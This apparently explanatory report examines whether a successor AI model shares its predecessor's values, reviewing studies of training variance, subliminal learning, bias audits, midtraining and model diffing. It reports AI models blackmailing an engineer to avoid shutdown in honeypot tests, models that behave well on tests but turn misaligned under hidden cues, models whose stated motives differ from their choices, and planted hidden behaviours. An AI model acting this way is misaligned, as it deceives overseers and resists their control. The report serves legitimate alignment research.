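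Even two identical models would have a measured correlation below 1, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a rate. To correct for this, the researchers split each model's answers into two halves and estimated the model's reliability from how well the rates in the two halves agreed. If *r* is the raw correlation and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities, the corrected correlation is *r* / √(ρ₁ρ₂). For example, a raw correlation of 0.90 with reliabilities of 0.95 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.95.

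The researchers also picked out the prompts that a model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten, and counted how many of them the other model failed to refuse as often:

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable failures that recur in the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Recipe, but not the pre-training run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither (same architecture and safety training) | 0.779 | 58.7% |

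Using a different base lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. The drop was almost the same when the researchers used different safety data with one of the recipes. Two of the researchers also labeled 1,200 answers by hand and again found that models with a shared base agreed more.

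The recipe mattered more for how often a model failed to refuse, accounting for about 49% of the variation in the models' overall rates, compared with 32% for the particular pre-training run and 19% for the order of the safety examples. So a developer who repeats a recipe has some reason to expect a similar overall rate of refusal, but much less reason to expect refusals in the same situations.

Fixing the seed recovered very little of the missing agreement when Chang and colleagues tried it. They repeated one pre-training run twice, with the same starting weights and the same order of data. The models they made from these runs correlated at 0.844 on average with those from the original run and with each other. For the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models from different seeds and 0.985 between models with a common base.

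Models agreed because they shared a finished base model. Sharing only the training recipe and seed was not enough, because large training runs are not exactly repeatable. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and rounding then gives slightly different sums. In a separate check, two runs from the same seed differed by about two parts in a million after the first training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of a full run, the repeated network was 94% as far from the original as a network trained from a different seed.

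These results come from one family of small models. The researchers tested models with 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters and found a similar gap at each size, but current frontier models are far larger. They also left out reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good outputs and that companies now use heavily. The automatic judge also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which the researchers' audit lowered to about 28%.

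### What a correlation of 0.984 leaves open

A correlation of 0.984 is high, but it is an average over thousands of prompts, so two models could still behave very differently on a few of them. For example, two models might each always refuse half of the 3,212 prompts and never refuse the other half. If they do the opposite of each other on 26 prompts, 13 in each direction, their correlation is 0.984. If they differ completely on only one prompt, it stays above 0.999. For a developer worried about one dangerous request, that prompt might matter more than all the others.

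Correlation also does not reveal some differences that affect every prompt. If the successor failed to refuse exactly twice as often as the predecessor on each prompt, the correlation would still be 1. A developer would have to compare the failure rates directly to notice the difference.

Much of the agreement between any two models comes from behavior that nearly all models share, since they tend to refuse blatant requests and fail on the hardest prompts. For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could separate these general effects from those specific to each combination of a request and its wording. Once they removed the general effects, the advantage of sharing a base rose from 0.210 to 0.525. Separate runs therefore agreed much less about particular combinations than their overall correlation suggested, and unanticipated situations are often new combinations of familiar things.

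The prompts are also a sample from public collections that people wrote to test refusals, and every one contained a harmful request. The study shows that a common base is associated with close agreement on prompts of this kind, but not how closely the same models would agree about reporting fraud or obeying an instruction to shut down. To extend the result to those cases, the developer has to assume that a common base has much the same effect there. The results from the 100 copies of BERT are a reason not to make that assumption automatically.

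Those copies may have diverged because they were learning a new task, and the swapped sentences tested something that the training examples had left open. Chang and colleagues' copies may have agreed because their safety training covered refusals directly and they differed only in the order of the training examples. Even on topics that training covers, agreement depends on the training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how far models sided with one US political party after post-training with three different seeds. The typical spread between seeds was about six times as large for some combinations of model and training method as for others.

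### Traits that pass through a common base

A correlation between models that share a base doesn't show how the base produces their agreement. Distillation experiments help because researchers can keep the training data the same and change only whether the two models have a common origin.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), this worked as long as the teacher and student shared a base model. Most of the signal was in a few places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. A reviewer comparing two such sequences would have seen nothing about owls in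 either.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason, summarized in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). If a student and its teacher start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change from those weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more specific mechanism. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a network's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the numbers it then generates gives the student a similar shift. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, so a shift that helped predict one model's numbers did not help predict another's.

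The effect extends beyond preferences to skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to general instructions. A student with the same base model, trained on those answers, reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters in the strongest version of the experiment, about 32 points above the base model. A student with a different base reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a similar student that learned from a teacher not trained to count letters.

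Later work has shown that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait without sharing its base. Tang and colleagues trained many students on number sequences written by a teacher, then counted how many became more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal than any student in a control group. When the teacher and student came from the same small model, 97% of students met this standard, and their probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their data in a different order, 19% met it, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. But when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word rather than its number sequences, sharing a base gave no consistent advantage.

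A common base can therefore make two networks respond alike to the same training, which supports the common-cause argument for a copy. The same evidence weakens the argument for a new base, because the post-training that gave the predecessor its good conduct may affect another network differently. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports such a difference between models that branched from one pre-training run and received identical post-training. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, branches that differed only in the last 1% of their pre-training text refused alike after the first stage of post-training but differently after the next.

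Subliminal learning also creates a risk for developers who rely on a common base, because a successor trained on text written by another copy of that base could pick up a trait of that copy, even if the text looks harmless. The developer would not find the drift by reading the training data, and would have to know which trait to test for.

### An audit repeated on successors

Companies rarely publish how much training a successor shares with its predecessor, but outsiders can still compare the two. Facchini (2026) did this with commercial models in *Auditing a Moving Target*. Each model read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their names and universities, which signaled gender, origin and education. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

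In all 16 runs, across models from five companies, founders from elite universities such as Harvard and Oxford received more money than founders from less famous ones. The successors to the original OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral models all had this bias. Facchini attributes it to similar training data, which reflect how investors have behaved in the past. If so, even the loosest degree of shared training can preserve the direction of a strong and common tendency.

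The size of the bias differed between the original models, where it ranged from 0.23 to 0.47 standard deviations of the amount invested, and their successors, where it ranged from 0.34 to 0.77. Its form could also change. DeepSeek's earlier model was about 7 percentage points more likely to fund elite founders, and its successor was about 33 points more likely. But among funded founders, the elite advantage fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so someone who checked only those amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

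OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still favored elite founders a year later, but its overall pattern of biases had changed by more than chance would explain. A company can change how it runs a model without renaming it, so a developer who builds on another company's model may not have a fixed earlier version to compare it with.

Some of the apparent change may be due to noise or the passage of time. Facchini repeated each model's run only once, and one model's bias grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks. Three of the four pairs consisted of an original from 2025 and a successor from 2026. Only the OpenAI pair was tested on the same day. The difference in elite bias between those two models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although their overall patterns did differ.

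The persistent finding was a bias, which illustrates that common causes preserve faults as readily as virtues. If the predecessor would deceive its users in some unforeseen situation, a successor with the same origin may well do so too.

### Copies, new runs and sister models

When a successor is a lightly retrained copy of an earlier model, their common base gives the developer good reason to think they are more likely to share values. The 0.984 correlation is close to a best case, though, because those copies received the same post-training examples in a different order. A real successor receives new examples, often chosen to change its behavior, and a small number can have a large effect. In one experiment, 2% of the training examples reversed a model's motivation. The developer therefore needs to know what the additional training contained as well as how much there was.

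Chang and colleagues' design also suggests a control. The developer could repeat the predecessor's own post-training with the examples in a new order, and measure how much the resulting model differs from the predecessor. If the successor differs by no more than that, the tests give no sign that the new examples changed anything. If it differs by much more, the new training had some effect, and the developer can look for the cause.

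Shared training is much weaker evidence about a successor trained from scratch. Broad tendencies may carry over, as the bias towards elite founders did, and the overall refusal rate may too if the recipe stays the same. But in Chang and colleagues' models, a new run of the same recipe agreed with the old run on particular prompts only slightly more than a run of a different recipe did. So the predecessor's good record in unusual situations is weak evidence about the successor, even if the company changed nothing on purpose.

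A developer with enough money could train many "sister" models from one recipe and test them all. This would show which behaviors the recipe produces consistently and which vary by chance. If 100 sisters all refused a certain request, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence, using the rule of three, that no more than about 3% of training runs would produce a sister that complies. If half of them complied, the developer would know not to rely on the recipe for requests of that kind.

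But if every sister answered the same 10,000 prompts, the developer would have a million answers, and none would come from a situation the prompts left out. Perfect agreement would be equally consistent with a recipe that always produces honest models and one that always produces *C*-honest models, which deceive as soon as condition *C* holds. Misleading training data could give every sister the same fault, just as the ink marks would mislead every skin-cancer classifier. Training more sisters reveals more about what varies between runs, but someone still has to think of *C* to find out what any of them would do under it.

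## Evidence from regularities in how values generalize

A developer would not have to think of *C* if there were a known law about how values spread from the situations in training to other situations. Suppose researchers had found that models trained for honesty by a particular method were also honest in every kind of situation their training had left out. The developer could then check that the successor had been trained by this method and was honest in ordinary cases, and infer that it would be honest in other cases too. A chemist similarly infers the melting point of a new sample of bismuth from the melting points of earlier samples.

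Researchers can test such a law by leaving a kind of situation out of training and then observing how the trained model behaves in it. Each kind they leave out counts as one test, because prompts of the kinds that training covered don't test the law, however many there are.

A law could rule out drift without guaranteeing good conduct. For example, a law that a certain way of training always produces the same flaw would rule out drift if the developer had trained both models that way.

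### Conduct that carries over to new situations

Some of the most encouraging results come from Anthropic, which tests its Claude models with "honeypots". These are fictional scenarios in which a model working on its own could gain something by acting badly, for example by blackmailing the engineer about to shut it down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in these scenarios.

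The researchers began with about 10,000 examples in which the model had faced a similar temptation and had not given in. Training on these lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then made new examples with an added instruction that led the model to discuss its ethical reasons, and deleted the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets, but training on the set with reasons lowered the rate to about 3%.

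In another set of examples, which was much less like the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, so the model had nothing to gain. Training on three million tokens (words or word fragments) of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the honeypots. The model trained on advice also scored best on overall misbehavior in a broader automated audit.

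The quality of the advice strongly affected the misconduct rate. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. When the researchers skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, about 19 times the rate under the full procedure.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

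The same work describes two released models that would have looked equivalent on the blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4.5 never resorted to it, even without such training. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. A developer who knew about this difference in training would have had a reason to trust Opus 4.5 more outside the test.

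Kutasov and colleagues suggest that training on the test generalized so badly because, when safety training leaves a gap, a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers say they do not fully understand why their methods work and cannot rule out harmful conduct in scenarios their tests miss.

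### Predicting how a value spreads

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied much simpler agents, for which they could write down a law. Each agent was a network trained to move through mazes to an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. The researchers then trained most of the agents to reach a different object. They tested 108 of these agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. Some objects had a color or shape that did not appear in any agent's training.

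Training did not determine how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices might have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In their model, the agent chooses an object with score *a* over one with score *b* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). They estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining quarter. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time.

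So the agents had consistent preferences about things they had never been trained to choose between. But the scores came from the same agents' choices in other unfamiliar mazes, so this is a form of sampling evidence. To predict choices from training alone, Brown and Young described each agent's values with a list of ten numbers, *w*, one for each color and shape. A matrix, *S*, adjusts for how easily the network learns each feature and how often it confuses one with another. An object's value is *φ* · *Sw*, where *φ* has ones for the object's features and zeros for all others.

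In this model, training on a goal makes the smallest change to the ten numbers that brings the goal's value to a fixed target, *t*. The new list is approximately:

*w* + [(*t* − *φ* · *Sw*) / ‖*S*ᵀ*φ*‖²] *S*ᵀ*φ*

Suppose the network learns every feature equally easily and never confuses them, all ten numbers start at 0, and the target is 1. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 0.5 each, so a black cross is already worth 0.5. If the second goal is a black cross, training adds the remaining 0.5 by raising "cross" to 0.75 and "black" to 0.25, while "red" stays at 0.5. The agent now values a black cross at 1 and a red cross at 1.25, so it would tend to prefer its old goal to its new one.

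An agent trained only on black crosses would also value them at 1. The two agents would behave alike in mazes that contained no other objects, but only one would be drawn to red objects. A developer who knew the law and both training histories could predict this difference without testing either agent with a red object.

The real agents showed the same pattern. Values from the first stage persisted through the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, the new feature gained less than it would have otherwise. Brown and Young fitted their model only to agents with one stage of training, and it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages more accurately than any of four alternative models. But one alternative that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so Brown and Young's model may not yet describe the effect of order correctly. The experiments also used only one type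 of network, one kind of task and one random seed per agent.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for regularities among 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained separate copies of four base language models, each to follow a single value, and compared two training methods on 49 of the values. They then tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two of the 66 values called for different actions, and had another AI model score how far each copy acted on each value.

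Let *a* be the original model's average score for a value, between 0 and 1, and *a′* the score of a copy trained on some other value. If the score rose, Liu and colleagues measured the effect as (*a′* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. If it fell, they used (*a′* − *a*)/*a*. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 is an effect of 0.5, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 is an effect of −0.5. They computed a 49-by-66 table of effects for each combination of base model and training method.

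They then asked whether anyone could have predicted these tables before training. An automatic measure of how similar two values' descriptions are was almost useless for predicting whether the values would rise and fall together. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.05, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The best methods used the model's activations, meaning its internal activity as it processes text. In one of them, the researchers recorded how activations differed between answers that followed a value and answers that opposed it, then compared these differences across values, which gave a correlation of 0.45.

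A measure of similarity could not have scored much above 0.89, because the similarity between two values is the same in either direction, while the effects of training on them may differ. For example, training on kindness might affect honesty more than training on honesty affects kindness. The score of 0.45 is about half that maximum, and it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how the effects rank.

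Even a weak prediction can help a developer decide what to test. Liu and colleagues cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer who plans to make the successor warmer could use the activations to look for other values that this training is likely to weaken. The pattern of similarities between values was also similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so a regularity found in the predecessor may also hold in a successor with a different base model.

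But the predictions concern average scores for values that somebody has already listed. If the successor became slightly more honest in most scenarios but deceptive in a rare kind of scenario, its average score for honesty could still rise.

### Two models that ordinary tests would pass

Midtraining is a stage between pre-training and post-training in which the developer continues to train the base model on chosen documents. The developer may hope that documents about good motives will settle how the model interprets later examples, where those examples fit more than one motive. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this hope on models of up to 110 billion parameters, in four steps:

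1. They midtrained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about AI clerks in an invented world, who assign crews to trading voyages. The clerks follow a "Charter" of rules about such things as a crew's skill and how recently it last worked. The Charter never mentions price.
2. They trained the model to follow ordinary instructions.
3. They fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignment tasks in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. In one task, for example, only one of five crews had enough skill for the voyage, and that crew's price was also the lowest, at 405 coins against 510 for the next.
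4. They gave it tasks in which the Charter favored one crew and price favored another.

The fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, since a clerk who cared only about rules would have given the same answers as one who cared only about money. The midtrained model followed the Charter in 90% of the conflicts, while a model midtrained on documents about thrifty clerks chose the cheapest crew in 92%. So the documents determined which motive each model learned from the ambiguous examples.

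The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with one change. They replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with tasks in which the Charter and the price conflicted and the clerk chose the cheapest crew. The midtrained model now followed the Charter in only 13% of conflicts. Five times as much midtraining hardly helped:

| Midtraining | Fine-tuning examples | Chose the Charter's crew | Chose the cheapest crew |
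|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 190 million tokens | All ambiguous | 90% | 7% |
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 2% favor price | 13% | 82% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | All ambiguous | 89% | 8% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 2% favor price | 17% | 78% |
| Unrelated text | All ambiguous | 37% | 55% |
| Unrelated text | 2% favor price | 5% | 92% |

Two smaller models reversed in the same way, from 75% to 5% and from 65% to 9%. The effect was weaker in the other direction. When 2% of the examples favored the Charter, the model midtrained on thrift chose the cheapest crew in 46% of conflicts, down from 92%.

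The 164 examples plausibly had so much influence, despite being so few, because they were the only ones that distinguished the two motives, and all of them favored the same one. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so they did not push training toward either, just as 10,000 matching answers did not change the odds between sameness and a hidden difference.

Baines and colleagues also gave both versions of the Charter model ordinary chat tests. They asked the models about the Charter's rules, how they would pick a crew, and how they would handle similar real-world problems, such as breaking a tie between two equally qualified nurses. They also asked whether the models would follow a fairness policy or buy from a cheaper supplier. The two versions knew the rules equally well and said they preferred following rules to making money about equally often.

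Suppose the version trained only on ambiguous examples is the predecessor and the other is its successor. They share a base model, midtraining and 98% of their fine-tuning examples. They give similar answers in conversation and would presumably agree on ambiguous assignments, since both learned from thousands of them. The successor would pass a routine comparison as equivalent, even though its motive has changed in the one respect the midtraining was meant to fix.

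When the researchers raised the price of the Charter's crew, the first version kept choosing it, while the second abandoned it more and more often. A handful of such conflict tasks would have exposed the difference, but a tester would have had to think of separating the rules from the price. Even that might not have been enough. The question about the cheaper supplier separated the two, but the models answered it alike because it asked what they would do instead of having them assign a crew.

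The midtrained motive also had less influence when the researchers replaced fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous tasks, without written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing often considered the Charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. In these experiments, a model's statements about its motives were a poor guide to the motive it acted on.

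### Rules that nobody demonstrated

A different experiment is more relevant to the developer's question about unanticipated situations. Seven of the Charter's rules can decide which crew gets a voyage. Baines and colleagues described all seven in the midtraining documents but demonstrated only five in fine-tuning, where every example this time followed the Charter. One of the two rules left out of fine-tuning barred crews that had already made three voyages that week.

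The models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without midtraining on the Charter. On the other two rules, midtraining raised the largest model's success rate from 19% to 53% and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers also removed worked examples of those two rules from the midtraining documents, leaving only general descriptions.

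In another test, they taught models an invented version of Python with eight unusual rules but demonstrated only four of them. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed the other four less and less. So a model can get better at everything its trainers demonstrate while getting worse at something they only described.

These tasks are invented, and Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition, so the exact percentages could change if someone repeated the work. AI companies may also have better methods than the published ones. But the researchers tested the regularity as one should test a law, by varying the conditions one at a time, and they found that small changes broke it.

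### The same training with different results

Other groups have also found that the effects of midtraining depend on later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in settings close to those documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned ones. But at Anthropic, the benefits of constitutional documents persisted after reinforcement learning and extended to tests quite different from the documents. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, and nobody has shown which of these explains the different results.

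In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers on subjects unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. This is the best-known regularity in how values generalize, and it appeared to show that narrow training in bad conduct makes a model worse in general.

The rule does not hold even within a single pre-training run. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same fine-tuning on insecure code to many checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during pre-training. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly over the run.

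Standard measures did not show these changes. The error in predicting text fell smoothly, and scores on common benchmarks were stable. But on tests where a shortcut and real understanding lead to different answers, the same network could switch back and forth between the two during training. One test listed sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer was 8, so continuing the sequence would give the wrong answer. A model with 32 billion parameters got 81% of such problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion.

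Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a problem compete for capacity in the network, and that the most recent training data determines which one prevails. If so, a law that predicts generalization from the post-training examples alone is incomplete. A developer could apply the predecessor's exact post-training to another base model with the same benchmark scores and get values that generalize differently. Their finding adds to the evidence that separate training runs vary, since it shows variation between stages of a single run.

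*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training the model on good conduct afterwards, and "inoculation prompting", which adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behavior so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. Each remedy could make a model look well behaved on standard tests, but when the input contained certain cues, the model was as broadly misaligned as one that had received no remedy.

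Such a model is close to a real case of *C*-honesty, and the paper warns that the cues can be hard to predict or list in advance. A developer who used only standard tests to compare it with a model that had never been misaligned might find no difference. Ordinary training can therefore produce a hidden difference that nobody intended, so the starting probability of such a difference should not be negligible when a successor's training data contained some bad conduct.

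Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment, not a measurement, but it draws on the company's experience with its own models. It makes the encouraging results on reasons and advice, which also came from Anthropic, look more like exceptions that need explaining than examples of a general law.

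### When a regularity may be projected

Goodman asked which regularities we may project from observed cases onto new ones. For trained values, the answer depends partly on how varied the tests were. Suppose a training method produced good conduct in each of 50 kinds of situation that researchers had left out of training. By the rule of three, we could then be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 6% of kinds. But this assumes that the 50 kinds are a random sample of those the successor will meet, and researchers can't randomly sample kinds that nobody has thought of.

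Fifty versions of the blackmail scenario would provide little more evidence than one. Going from giving advice to acting alone under temptation is a bigger change, so the result from Kutasov and colleagues is stronger evidence than a larger gain on near copies of the test would be. But varying the situations is not enough. If Baines and colleagues had tried hundreds of new assignment tasks but kept the fine-tuning purely ambiguous, they would have concluded that midtraining reliably determines a model's motive. They discovered how fragile this effect was by varying the training.

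Knowing the mechanism behind a regularity can make up for some missing variety in the evidence, as knowing atomic structure does for bismuth. It also helps developers predict where the regularity is likely to fail. If Claude's good conduct depends on the network taking itself to be Claude, as the experiment with other names suggests, developers should expect problems when a customer gives the model a different name and character. Without that explanation, a change of name would seem irrelevant.

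A regularity is also more trustworthy if it has been used to predict something surprising before anyone looked. In 1871, the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict an unknown metal with a density of about 6 grams per cubic centimeter. When a French chemist found the metal, gallium, in 1875, he first measured a density of 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, and a purer one gave 5.9. His prediction was more accurate than the first measurement, which would not be expected if the table merely fitted the elements already known.

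Research on trained values has had a few modest successes at prediction. Brown and Young's model, fitted to one stage of training, predicted the results of two stages. Wen and colleagues used tests that took little compute to pick one checkpoint that should generalize well and one that should generalize badly, then gave both the same post-training. The first resisted 53% of attacks in which somebody writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue, and the second resisted 21%. But researchers recognized emergent misalignment as a regularity only after it had appeared, and they then found that its direction varied.

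No regularity in the values of language models yet does well on all these standards. The law found in maze agents has a clear mathematical form and has made successful predictions, but only about mazes. The effects of training in reasons have carried over to very different tests, but the mechanism is uncertain, and nobody has reported whether 2% of conflicting examples would undo them. If a successor had such training and its developer had searched the rest of the data for conflicting examples, the odds that the two models have the same values, rather than a hidden difference, should rise somewhat above 5 to 1, though these findings don't show by how much.

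A developer could improve on this by using each new model to test the regularity. People outside the team would choose an unfamiliar kind of situation, and the team would write down what the regularity predicts there before running the successor in it. Even an unreliable regularity can help testers who know how a model was trained think of situations they might otherwise have missed. Someone who knew that a maze agent had once learned to seek red crosses would think of putting something red in the maze, and someone who knew about the 164 examples would think of making the Charter's crew expensive.

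## Evidence from comparing the models' internals

A developer can also compare the insides of the two networks, where a changed value might be detectable even if no test has revealed it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken this to how programmers review a new version of a program by reading the lines that changed. They think it could help find "unknown unknowns", tendencies that no existing test covers.

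### Activations, features and probes

A language model represents each token in a prompt as a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer in turn calculates an adjustment from these numbers and adds it to them, and the final values determine the probabilities for the next token. Such numbers are called activations, and unlike the model's weights, they change with every input.

Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons, small units that each compute a single number. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each. Most researchers assume that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of possible activations, and call that direction a feature. If a network has a feature for French, for example, its activations lie further along that direction when the text has more to do with French.

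A probe measures how far a model's activations lie along one direction. To build a probe for deception, a researcher collects activations from honest and deceptive answers and finds the direction *w* that best separates them. The probe's score for a new input with activations *h* is *w* · *h*. The researcher can also steer the model by adding a multiple of *w* to its activations while it writes, to see whether its answers change.

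A probe can find only what its builder thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more open-ended tool. One copy of a model learns to describe activations in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activations from that description. The reconstruction works only if the description contains much of the same information. Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model had interpreted a conversation as a test without saying so.

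Two models can refuse the same request for different reasons, and comparing their activations may show this on a prompt the developer has already tried. If the successor refuses to help with theft only when it recognizes a test, its refusal should depend on a feature that the predecessor's refusal doesn't depend on.

### Subtracting one model from another

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes *model diffing* as the search for differences in two models' features or in the circuits that connect them. Researchers typically run both models on the same text, find directions in which their activations differ, work out what those directions mean, and steer along them to see whether they affect behavior.

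*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the internals of 33 models that had received extra training for a narrow purpose with those of the original models they came from. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad advice, six to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one to express a love of cats. The researchers ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through both models in each pair. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged each model's activations in a middle layer across the texts and subtracted one average from the other.

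The differences reflected the extra training even though the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers translated the cat-loving model's difference into words, the results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the response included a "cozy cat coffee".

The researchers then gave these clues to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the clues did so for only 39%, although it could send 50 prompts. Both agents knew that somebody had trained the model further and that the resulting behavior might be hidden, but had no hint of the subject.

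These models may have been unusually easy to read, because every training example shared a theme. Mixing one part unrelated text into ten parts training data greatly weakened the traces. With equal parts, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. Most successors receive similarly broad training, so the 91% success rate probably doesn't apply to them.

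*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) had more success with diluted training by comparing the scores that two models give to every possible next word. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the researchers listed the words whose scores had risen most, then counted which words were listed most often. On models with many planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases. A behavioral comparison of only the written answers would miss this information, because a word can become much more likely and still almost never appear.

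### A difference that no output shows

A change in values could also leave every probability on ordinary text as it was. To find a change like that, a developer can compare the weights themselves. Suppose a layer adds *Wm* to the activations, where *m* is the activity of its neurons and *W* is a matrix of weights. If further training changes *W* by Δ*W*, the layer also adds Δ*Wm*, which we can write as a sum of simple parts:

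Δ*Wm* = σ₁(*v*₁ · *m*)*u*₁ + σ₂(*v*₂ · *m*)*u*₂ + …

Here *v*₁ is a pattern of neuron activity, *u*₁ is the direction that the layer adds when this pattern occurs, and σ₁ is the strength of the effect. If the pattern never occurs on ordinary text, *v*₁ · *m* is zero there and the first part adds nothing, so no output on that text can reveal it. But the developer can still calculate σ₁ and *u*₁ from the weights, without running either model.

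Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on copies of a four-billion-parameter model in which they had planted hidden behaviors. One copy mentioned whales on 94% of prompts that contained a certain string of characters and 0% of those that didn't. The researchers calculated the main directions of change in each layer's weights and translated them into a ranking of about 72,500 words. Their best method ranked a whale-related word first.

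Comparing next-word scores on ordinary text also put "whale" first, because the training had made the word slightly more likely everywhere. The researchers then trained another copy to keep the hidden behavior but show no sign of it on prompts without the string. Comparing scores now ranked no whale-related word higher than 8,582nd, while comparing weights still ranked one first. In 11 of 12 such tests with various hidden behaviors, comparing weights put a relevant word in the top ten. Other changes can prevent the weight comparison from detecting a difference, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found no method that always works.

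The researchers knew which words to look for, but a developer would not. In the whale example, the top-ranked words were "whale", "the", "for" and "s", in that order, and a developer would have to notice that "whale" mattered.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the string, but with normal answers throughout. One hidden behavior was complying with harmful requests, and the weight comparison revealed it through words such as "sorry" and "illegal". But these words also ranked high for the control, which had only received more training in refusing. A real successor has often had such training too, so a developer would see refusal words whether or not its values had drifted.

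### Successors with a different base

Subtracting weights makes sense only when the two models share a base, because separate training runs generally implement the same function in different weights. For other pairs, researchers can use a crosscoder, a network trained to represent both models' activations with a single list of features. A feature that helps represent only one model's activations indicates a difference between the models.

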